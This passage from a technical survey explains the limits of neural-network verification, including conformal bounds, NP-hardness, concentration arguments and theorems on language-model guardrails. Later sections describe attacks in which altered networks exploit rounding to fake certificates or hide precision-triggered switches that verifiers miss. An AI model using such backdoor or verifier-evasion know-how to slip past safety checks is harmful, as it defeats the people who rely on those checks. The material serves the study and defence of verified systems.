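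Researchers have begun to apply smoothing to the image encoders used in multimodal language models. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, instead of a label. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) average the representations of many noisy copies of a picture and prove that this average stays similar to the original picture's representation if changes to the picture stay within some radius. They measure similarity by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the encoder CLIP, similarity provably stayed above 0.5 within an average radius of 0.10. Adding a noise remover and a small correction network increased the average radius to 0.46.

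In those tests, the certified radius for most pictures was far smaller than the radius at which attacks began to succeed. Less than 1% of pictures had a certificate at radius 0.75, but the strongest attack failed on every picture at radius 1 and succeeded on only 2% at radius 2. The certificate extends to classifiers and image searches that compare representations by cosine similarity, but a language model that writes text from the representation could still change what it writes, even if its representation of the picture changes only slightly.

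### Approximating the samples

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder et al., 2026) presents a method meant to avoid most of this computation. The method treats most of the network as linear near the picture, estimates how noise would spread the output scores, and draws the 100,000 samples from a simple distribution fitted to that estimate. This reduced the time per ImageNet picture from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the time for a compact CIFAR-10 network fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

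Lin and colleagues' certified accuracies are hard to accept as guarantees because the confidence calculation covers the error from drawing samples but not the error in the fitted distribution. For ImageNet networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, they report 58.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while direct sampling gives 0.2%. A certificate at that radius requires the network to label at least 84% of a picture's noisy copies correctly, and direct sampling estimates that share by counting correct labels. If both figures describe the same network, the fitted distribution must be badly wrong for most pictures.

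### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal* methods account for approximation error by measuring it on examples. Suppose a fast program estimates a quantity that a slow one can calculate correctly. A researcher runs both on 999 calibration inputs and ranks the fast program's errors by how much each estimate was too high. A new input drawn from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that its error exceeds the 900th smallest is therefore at most 10%, so subtracting that 900th error from each later estimate gives a lower bound that is right at least 90% of the time.

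The programs can be networks of any size, because the method only needs to run them. The proof makes one assumption about the data, *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

Park and colleagues use this method to speed up smoothing. They train a second network to predict, from the unaltered image, what share of noisy copies would get the most common label. Calibration turns the prediction into a lower bound, and Cohen's formula turns the bound into a radius. One run of the new network replaces 10,000 runs of the original. On four datasets of small images, certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary sampling. The preparation takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after 50,000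 to 100,000 predictions.

In their main comparison, Park and colleagues allowed both their method and ordinary sampling a 25% chance of producing a wrong bound. This is useful for comparing the methods, but a 75% guarantee is weak protection. They also tested stricter settings, with error chances as low as 1%.

The exchangeability assumption is a more serious problem when there is an opponent. Cohen's guarantee holds for any picture, including one an opponent has chosen, because its only randomness is the noise the defender adds afterwards. A conformal guarantee holds only on average over pictures drawn from the calibration source. An opponent can look for a picture on which the second network is far too optimistic, and such pictures may be too rare to have affected the calibration. Park and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and recommend monitoring or recalibration if the inputs change.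 This helps with gradual changes, such as a new camera, but not against an opponent who sends one carefully chosen picture.

The same difficulty arises when researchers use conformal methods to bound a large network's outputs over a perturbation set. They draw random inputs from the set, run the network on them, and calibrate a region that contains, say, 99.9% of the outputs. An adversary would look for inputs that produce the remaining 0.1%.

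### Measuring the unsafe volume

An ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample, so it gives the same verdict on a controller that fails for one input in a billion and one that fails for half of all inputs. The task in *#DNN-Verification* is instead to count the inputs that break the property, or to find what share of the region's volume they fill. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), covers this problem and the related one of listing all the safe regions.

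An exact count can use the same splitting as branch and bound, but it continues until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Take the small network from the section on proofs, with its constant lowered to −0.25:

m(x) = −0.25 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

The margin is negative for *x* below −0.75. The first step halves the range from −1 to 1, and each of the next two steps halves the piece that remains undecided. This isolates the unsafe piece between −1 and −0.75, which makes up 12.5% of the range.

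Counting is at least as hard as verification, because a count of zero proves that the property holds. Marzari therefore also develops approximate methods with probabilistic guarantees. To list safe regions, a program can sample each piece, keep it if every sample passes, and split it otherwise. If 1,379 random samples from a piece all pass, at least 99.5% of its volume is safe, with 99.9% confidence. The number of samples needed per piece doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has, although the number of pieces may grow very quickly with more inputs. At this confidence level, a program that checks a thousand pieces could be wrong about one of them on average.

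The result is a map of where a controller tends to fail, which is useful for choosing between controllers, retraining them or keeping a robot away from those areas. Marzari uses such maps to design control barrier functions for robot navigation. The maps don't rule out adversarial inputs, because a piece of the mapped space that is 99.5% safe may contain a failing input right next to an ordinary one.

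A single bad input can also matter despite taking up very little of the input space. Marzari describes a robot that had learned to drive to a target using laser distance readings and usually got there. Formal verification found a set of readings that made it move back and forth endlessly. Adding an obstacle changed the readings, which let the robot escape and reach the target.

### Basin stability

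Researchers who study power grids, climate models and other complex physical systems often ask what share of disturbances a system recovers from. In 2013 Peter Menck and colleagues proposed *basin stability* as a measure of this share. A traditional stability analysis shows whether a very small disturbance dies away, and how fast, but not how large a disturbance the system can recover from.

The *basin* of an operating state is its region of attraction. To estimate basin stability, a researcher chooses a range of disturbances and how likely each one is, draws some at random, and simulates the system after each. The estimate is the share of runs that return to the operating state. If 900 of 1,000 runs return, the estimate is 90%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. This standard error is the same for any number of state variables, so the method can handle systems far too large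 for a grid of states.

A large basin can have an edge close to the operating point. Suppose two systems each have two state variables, and disturbances can move either system anywhere within 10 units of its operating point. System A recovers from everywhere except a wedge 3.6 degrees wide, whose tip is 0.1 units from the operating point. System B recovers only from states within 5 units of the operating point.

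| | Basin stability | Smallest disturbance that causes failure |
|---|---|---|
| System A | about 99% | 0.1 |
| System B | 25% | 5 |

System A is much safer than the other system against random disturbances, but an opponent who can choose the direction can make it fail with a push a fiftieth as strong as the other system would need. Random sampling would probably not reveal that such a small push is enough. A thousand simulations of system A would include about ten failures, nearly all after large disturbances. Only about one simulation in 12,000 would fail after a disturbance of less than 1 unit.

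A researcher can use the same simulations to record the distance to the nearest failure as well as the share that recover. That distance is an upper limit on the safety margin, and a search starting from the nearest failure may reduce that limit. A Lyapunov function can give a lower limit, because every state inside a proven region of attraction recovers.

Basin stability also assumes a single disturbance, after which the system is left alone. An opponent may keep pushing, as in the earlier example where a constant push of 0.4 could drive the state out of its region of attraction from any starting point. Basin stability counts a run as a recovery even if the system does damage on the way back, so a tank that overflows and then settles at its normal level would pass.

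## What theory says cannot be guaranteed

Verifiers run out of time on large networks, and random tests miss rare failures. Better tools may remove some of these limits, but mathematicians have proved that others will remain. Complexity theory shows that verifying neural networks exactly is hard in the worst case. Geometry shows that rare failures can lie close to most inputs, and computability theory shows that no program can correctly check every other program. Each result rests on assumptions that a particular system may not meet.

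### Encoding a logical formula as a network

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in the class are called *NP-complete*, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists think none exists.

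Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. They started from a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. The encoding works like this:

1. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not *x*" becomes 1 − x.
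2. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1.
3. The output adds up *y* for all *n* clauses, so it reaches *n* only if every clause is true.

To prove that the output is always below *n*, a verifier must show that no choice of values satisfies the formula. A counterexample is a choice that does satisfy it. A complete verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

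However, a network also accepts fractions as inputs. Take the eight possible "or" clauses that contain *a*, *b* and *c*, each with or without "not". Any choice of true and false values makes exactly one clause false. But if all three inputs are ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network counts all eight as true.

Katz and colleagues tried to keep each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a small number. But the expression equals 0 at x = ½, so ½ also passes. Requiring the expression to equal ε would work, because only 0 and 1 give that value within the allowed input range.

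Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified flaws in this part of the proof and a gap in another. The original proof had not shown that a counterexample can always be written with few enough digits to check quickly. They closed the gap by checking a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly find a counterexample of reasonable size if there is one. The theorem is therefore correct, and it holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

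A later encoding handles fractions more neatly. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives each clause the score

⅔ × [ReLU(q₁ − ½) + ReLU(q₂ − ½) + ReLU(q₃ − ½)] − ReLU((q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − ⅓)

This is ⅓ for a true clause and 0 for a false one. Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total. The eight clauses above can score at most 7/3, while eight clauses that can all be true at once can reach 8/3. Setting every input to ½ now gives −4/3.

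Soltanalian proved that adding a little random noise to the tidy weights of these networks doesn't make them easy to verify. No exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly. By contrast, noise removes the slow worst cases of the simplex method, which helps to explain why that method is fast in practice. Soltanalian's proof uses formulas in which either all the clauses can be true together or at least a tenth must be false. The gap between the two cases grows with the number of clauses, and noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 on every weight almost never closes it.

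### Why tools solve many instances anyway

An NP-completeness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but most of the instances people care about may still be easy. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

ReLUs are what make verification difficult. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that verifying a network without them reduces to linear programming, which computers do quickly. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification also takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. The number of layers or units per layer predicts difficulty less well. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification remains NP-hard for networks only four units wide.

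In practice, verifiers don't have to split on every ReLU. Katz and colleagues found that ignoring or discarding ReLUs during the search shrank the search space at least tenfold. This is how the winner of the 2026 competition settled 94% of its tasks despite the theorem.

A verifier can also give up completeness. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* that a verifier that only computes bounds takes time proportional to the number of weights times the number of passes through the network. They also argue that complete verifiers need exponential time in the worst case, but their argument covers only verifiers that examine the network's linear pieces one at a time. It doesn't rule out a faster method that works differently. The main reason to doubt that a fast complete verifier exists is still that the problem is NP-complete.

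Proving that a network is safe may be harder than proving that one is unsafe. Every unsafe network has a short counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. Most complexity theorists believe that some safe networks have no comparably short proof of safety. In the competition, proofs of safety usually took more work than counterexamples, which fits this pattern.

Hardness affects how long it takes to find a proof, but if a sound verifier finishes, its certificate is just as valid for a network from a hard family as for one from an easy family. However, the certificate assumes that the weights are known exactly, and some may vary within a tolerance, for example in analogue hardware. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that verification is then NP-hard even for networks without ReLUs, however tight the tolerance.

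### Rare failures close to most inputs

Suppose an input consists of *n* values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its typical length is √n, or about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. If a system fails on a share *p* of these inputs, the share of inputs within distance *r* of a failure is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, as in randomized smoothing. This is the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*. For a failure rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −3.09, which gives these results:

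| Distance *r* | Share of inputs within *r* of a failure, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 13.8% |
| 3.09 | 50% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 6.18 | 99.9% |

So at least half of all inputs lie within 3.09 of a failure, although a typical input has length 55.

The inequality holds because failures are farthest from other inputs when they all lie behind one flat boundary. If 0.1% of inputs are behind it, the boundary is 3.09 from the centre, and half of all inputs are within 3.09 of a failure. In any other arrangement, at least as many inputs are within any given distance of a failure. For example, suppose the system fails on the longest 0.1% of inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all inputs have lengths between 53 and 58, and the longest 0.1% start at about 57.6. Half of all inputs are then within 2.2 of a failure.

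The distance of 3.09 is the same in any number of dimensions, but inputs get longer as dimensions are added. With ten values, 3.09 is about the length of a typical input. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture it is 5.6% of the typical length, and with the 150,528 values of a large photograph it is 0.8%. An opponent who could spread the change evenly over the CIFAR-10 picture would move each value by only 0.056 standard deviations. But if the system fails only when the first value exceeds 3.09, the opponent has to make a large change to that value, which might be easy to notice.

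The inequality also implies that half of all inputs can have a safety margin of more than 10 units from a failure only if the failure rate is below about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Confirming such a rate by random testing would take about 4 × 10²³ tests without a failure, by the 3/n rule.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied a similar effect in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Some networks made so few errors that large random tests found none, yet an optimisation program found errors close to typical points. Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away the errors could be for a given error rate, and the trained networks came close to that limit, so their error rates almost entirely explained why the errors were so near.

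Other papers extended the argument to more kinds of data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, covers data spread over a sphere or a cube, as long as the data are not packed too densely anywhere. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues, covers a broad family of distributions with *concentration of measure*, meaning that almost all of the data lie close to any set that contains a fixed share of them.

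### Natural pictures and perfect classifiers

Neighbouring pixels in a picture tend to be alike, so their values are not independent and random like those in television static. Recognisable pictures probably occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pictures. If a set of pictures varied in only 20 independent directions, the typical length would be about 4.5, and a distance of 3.09 would be more than two-thirds of that.

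Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound weakens as the data become more densely packed, and that it may be too weak to imply anything about real pictures. They also point out that extra pixels are not harmful in themselves. Copying each pixel of a handwritten digit into a block of four gives the picture four times as many dimensions, but it also doubles the distance between any two digits, so the opponent needs a change twice as long.

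Mahloujifar and colleagues later estimated the effect for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They found that concentration explains only part of the vulnerability of existing classifiers and does not rule out much more robust ones. People also recognise pictures despite the changes that fool networks, which is another reason to think that better classifiers are possible. However, the theorems cover only failures on inputs that the distribution can produce. An attacker can also use altered pictures that no camera would take, so a classifier can be unsafe even if the theorems don't imply that it is vulnerable.

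The theorems don't apply to a system with exactly zero failures, because they concern the distance to the nearest failure and such a system has none. For the two spheres, a program that compares each point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly, with a safety margin of 0.15. Making failures rarer helps much less than eliminating them. In the Gaussian example, cutting the failure rate from 0.1% to one in a million increases the 50% distance only from 3.09 to 4.75. The geometry is therefore a reason to prefer a proof that a region contains no failures over a low measured error rate.

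Even a perfect classifier can't always be certified, because a certificate normally requires the same label throughout the perturbation set. Suppose two true classes each cover half of the Gaussian inputs, with no gap between them. At most 0.2% of inputs are more than 3.09 from the other class. A perfect classifier has to change its label at the border, so at least 99.8% of inputs can't have certificates of that radius. In that case the specification is wrong, because it forbids correct answers. The two spheres avoid this problem because they have a gap between them.

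### Rice's theorem

A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so a complete verifier can settle any question about it, given enough time. Ordinary programs may run forever, and some questions about them are *undecidable*, meaning that no single method can answer them correctly for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop, is undecidable. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none have.

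No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs a harmless simulation of M and deletes a file if and only if M stops. A checker that always gave the right answer for these new programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. If the program is unsafe, a long enough run will reveal it, but however long it runs without incident, the next number could still trigger the action.

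Another program starts at 0, keeps adding 2, and performs the forbidden action if the total is ever odd. It also runs forever, but the proof that it is safe takes one line, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but we can still prove that some particular programs are safe.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

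A *guardrail* is a filter or rule that stops a language model from accepting forbidden requests or giving forbidden answers. In December 2025 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argued that no set of guardrails can be fully robust. The argument in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that any consistent, checkable set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev follows a version of the theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

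1. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one text. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so for some forbidden prompt *x* it is true that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
2. Suppose a checker could confirm a proof of this statement for some *x*. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that *x*.
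3. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store *n*. For a billion, that is 30 bits. If *n* is large enough, the search program is shorter than *n* bits and still outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement it has just proved.

No checker that accepts only valid proofs can confirm every true statement about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy.

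That conclusion doesn't follow. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden, which doesn't require knowing that length. A policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb", for example. There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, but a simple word search blocks all of them and nothing else. Someone could ask about explosives in other words, but that is a flaw in the policy, which the guardrail enforces perfectly.

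Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect guardrail. But a list that included each forbidden prompt separately would be too long to write or store. A model might use 100,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words), which can form 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens. This practical obstacle is serious, but it is unrelated to Gödel. It comes from the number of possible inputs, which also makes it impossible to list all versions of a picture.

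*IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June as a mathematical proof that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust". NIST concluded that developers should stop treating security as something they can finish. It recommended that they keep searching for new attacks, update guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

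This is good advice, but the evidence for it comes from experience. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in their inventors' tests, and nobody has a precise definition of a harmful request that a proof could use. Vassilev's theorem adds little to this evidence, since it would apply equally to a policy that a word search enforces perfectly.

### Which policies allow a perfect guard

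Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define an *exact guard* as a program that blocks every forbidden output of a language model and lets every permitted one through. They prove that if the model can produce every possible text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some program can always work out whether a text is forbidden. This holds because an exact guard is itself such a program. Using a more capable model as the guard therefore cannot make an exact guard possible for an undecidable policy.

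| What the policy forbids | Can enforcement be exact? |
|---|---|
| Texts that contain a banned phrase | yes |
| False statements of arithmetic | no, by Gödel's theorem |
| Programs that would ever perform a harmful action | no, by Rice's theorem |
| The same, if every program must stop within a limit that its text determines | yes, by running each program |
| Messages that would lead a perfectly obedient reader with unlimited time and memory to do harm | no |
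| Any fixed set of texts, if outputs have a maximum length | yes, in principle |
| Harmful actions that a monitor can see and stop as they are about to happen | yes |

Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct them, and the policy would be decidable. The errors can still be rare. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that rate. The theorem doesn't give a general way to build that guard, and a low average error rate is limited protection against an opponent who picks the outputs. They also warn that the result about the obedient reader doesn't cover persuading people, who don't carry out every instruction exactly.

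A time limit makes questions about programs decidable, but not necessarily easy. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs the checker on itself. If the checker labels it safe before the time limit, the program performs the forbidden action, and if the checker labels it unsafe, the program does nothing. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly the whole time limit on this program, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program and observing it in isolation. Such difficulties were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. This is reassuring about programs that cause the problem by accident, but less so about programs written by an opponent.

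A gatekeeper can avoid having to judge every program, though, by admitting only those that come with a safety proof a simple checker can verify. It will reject some safe programs, including the Goldbach program while the conjecture remains unproved, but it won't admit a harmful one if the checker is sound and the specification is correct.

Engineers who verify a particular system have even more freedom, because they can design it to make a proof possible. They can limit its memory, make sure every loop ends, and leave out features they can't analyse. Amer and colleagues cite a verified operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, as an example consistent with Rice's theorem. Its developers had to prove only one program correct, and they could change the code when a proof failed.

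## Attacks on verified systems

Researchers have looked for failures in certified systems. Some exploited rounding errors or found mistakes in the verifiers. Others accepted the proofs and looked for harmful inputs that the specification allows.

### Rounding errors in the network

In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can make certificates false, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. They attacked complete verifiers, whose exact answers leave no margin for such errors. They looked for images whose distance from the point where the label changes was almost exactly ε, the certified radius, so that a tiny rounding error was enough to put a misclassified image inside the certified region.

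The Lipschitz check, m(x) > L × ε, has some slack because *L* is usually larger than it needs to be, and Murray asked whether that slack is enough. The program under attack was a strong target because other researchers had formally verified it and it calculates with exact fractions. But the networks ran in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits.

The search started from a test picture and used a standard attack to change its label. It then repeatedly halved the distance back towards the original until it had two almost identical pictures with different labels. Murray stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each of three networks. The certificates' radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel value by one step out of 255 moves a picture about 2,000 times farther than the largest of these radii, so two different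 ordinary image files can't be that close together.

A second search used ordinary image files and the standard radii: 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.25 for the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST, and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. It found no misclassified picture within the radius of any certified test picture. This doesn't prove that none exists, but the rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most pictures pass the check by a comfortable margin.

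An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and *L* doesn't depend on added constants, so the certificates stay the same. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the small values that determine the label pick up large rounding errors.

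The altered network still classified 98.33% of test pictures correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at the standard radius, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates with ordinary image files. After similar changes, the search refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. Anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted source therefore has to consider its arithmetic too.

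### A check that allows for rounding

A larger *L* can't solve the problem. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant limits the change in output per unit of distance. Murray instead adds two error terms to the check:

m(x) > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

Here m(x) is the margin the computer reports for the original picture. The exact margin may be lower by up to E₁. Moving to another picture within ε can reduce the exact margin by up to L × ε, and the computer's result for that picture may be lower again by up to E₂. If the reported margin is larger than E₁ + L × ε + E₂, the label can't change.

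The error bounds grow from layer to layer because each layer can multiply the incoming error by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The method must also prove that no number becomes too large for the computer to store.

The new check rejected every false certificate the searches had found and certified nothing at the standard radii on the altered networks. The table shows its effect on certified accuracy for ordinary networks. EMNIST-Balanced is a collection of handwritten letters and digits. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment to measure the actual size of the errors and tighten the bounds.

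| Pictures | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and its inputs are large compared with the radius. The largest input in the CIFAR-10 region is about 207 times as long as the radius. On another character-recognition task the ratio is 35, and a network of the same design loses less than one percentage point.

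Precision is a bigger obstacle than speed. The check takes at most 16 milliseconds per picture on a laptop, but with 16-bit numbers the method certified nothing on any of the networks, and specialised AI chips often use 16 bits or fewer. Some of the implementation gap also remains, because a proof assistant has checked the theory but nobody has formally verified the Python program that applies it.

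Rounding in a certifier's own calculations can also make its results wrong. Murray cites 2024 work in which Jiankai Jin and colleagues found that rounding had made some certified radii too large, and that the extra region contained adversarial examples.

### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Szász and colleagues used rounding as a hidden switch in a neural network. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They added a unit that calculates this sum to an MNIST classifier and used its output to trigger wrong labels in only one precision. The classifier's accuracy was 0.11% in that precision and 98.11% in the other.

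The order of additions can also work as a switch, because it changes the rounded result. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of pictures processed together. One of the altered networks, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at once.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier passed only if it detected the hidden behaviour every time.

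| Hidden switch | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

These verifiers allow for rounding when they calculate bounds, but they add the numbers in one particular order. The resulting interval always contains the exact answer, but it may not contain the result another machine would get by adding in a different order. Szász and colleagues think the four configurations that passed the harder test were lucky, for example because their intervals happened to be wider. The hardest switch is more of a warning than a working attack, because it did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried.

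Dániel Zombori and colleagues hid switches in networks in 2021, but their attack relied on numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation software, so it did not work on verifiers that only propagate bounds. The newer attacks also work on those verifiers, by exploiting the difference between the verified model and the network that runs.

One remedy is to fix the precision and the order of operations in the deployed system and have the verifier follow both exactly. Another is to use an error bound that holds for every order of operations. Murray's error terms provide such a bound for the additions within each weighted sum, as long as the network runs in the assumed precision. They would probably stop the certifier from approving a network with such a switch, because its enormous weights would make the error bounds enormous too. The theory does not yet cover hardware that merges several operations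 or handles them in a non-standard way.

### Verifying the code itself

Software verifiers seem well suited to this problem, since they analyse the program that runs instead of an idealised network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) use the activation function x/(|x| + 1) to show how the two can differ. The function always increases with *x* in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for a slightly larger *x*.

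Manino and colleagues wrote 912 tests in the programming language C with known answers, ranging from single functions to neural networks with 170,000 parameters. Eight leading software verifiers gave the right answer in 11% of cases on average, gave a wrong one in 3%, and reached no verdict in the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. Much of the difficulty is the size of the networks, because the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools have improved over the years but are not ready to verify neural network code.

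### Testing verifiers with known answers

Neural network verifiers are large programs, and their bugs can go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answer to most hard benchmarks. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof looks the same as a true one. Researchers have therefore built test cases with known answers.

SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. The attack in the simple baseline tool SuperSimple found none of them, while the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, turns logical formulas into networks in much the same way as the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution, and the correct verdict is known for every network.

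Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built the opposite kind of test, in which the label is certain to stay the same. One of their constructions starts with a layer that calculates

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

for each input value *x*. Between *a* and *b* both ReLUs give 0, so the result is always *t*. If every allowed change keeps the inputs in that range, the rest of the network receives the same numbers each time, and its answer can't change. The rest can be as large and complicated as the researchers like. Any verifier that reports a counterexample for such a network is wrong. Using tests like these, Troxell and colleagues found several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers, and one bug.

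### Wrong results in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition received penalties for wrong results in the regular track. The table gives each tool's penalty total, from Ladner and colleagues, and the benchmark where most of its penalties occurred.

| Tool | Wrong results | Benchmark with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86) |
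| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | distorted handwritten digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they can't be read as counts of false proofs. Agate's developer found that a last-minute bug had spoiled its counterexamples. Three tools received all their penalties on the two benchmarks built to expose errors. One of the three was the winner, whose own team had proposed SoundnessBench.

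A tool can report unsound results and still receive almost no penalties. SobolBox tests a network at many points, searches for its highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer says these results are unsound, but the organisers counted 204 of them as proofs and gave the tool only two penalties. Those 204 properties may well all be true, but SobolBox's failure to find a violation does not prove them.

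Rounding also makes counterexamples difficult to judge. Suppose a property requires a network's output to stay below 1, and the highest possible output is 0.99995. In earlier years, with a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could have proved the property while another submitted the input that gives 0.99995 as a counterexample, and both answers could have counted as correct.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the input through the network with a fixed version of standard software, and it counts as a full counterexample only if the output violates the property with no tolerance. If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't be used against a tool that claimed a proof. The correct proof in the example would no longer be at risk. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains for outputs extremely close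 to the limit, because the software that judges them also rounds.

### Proofs that another program can check

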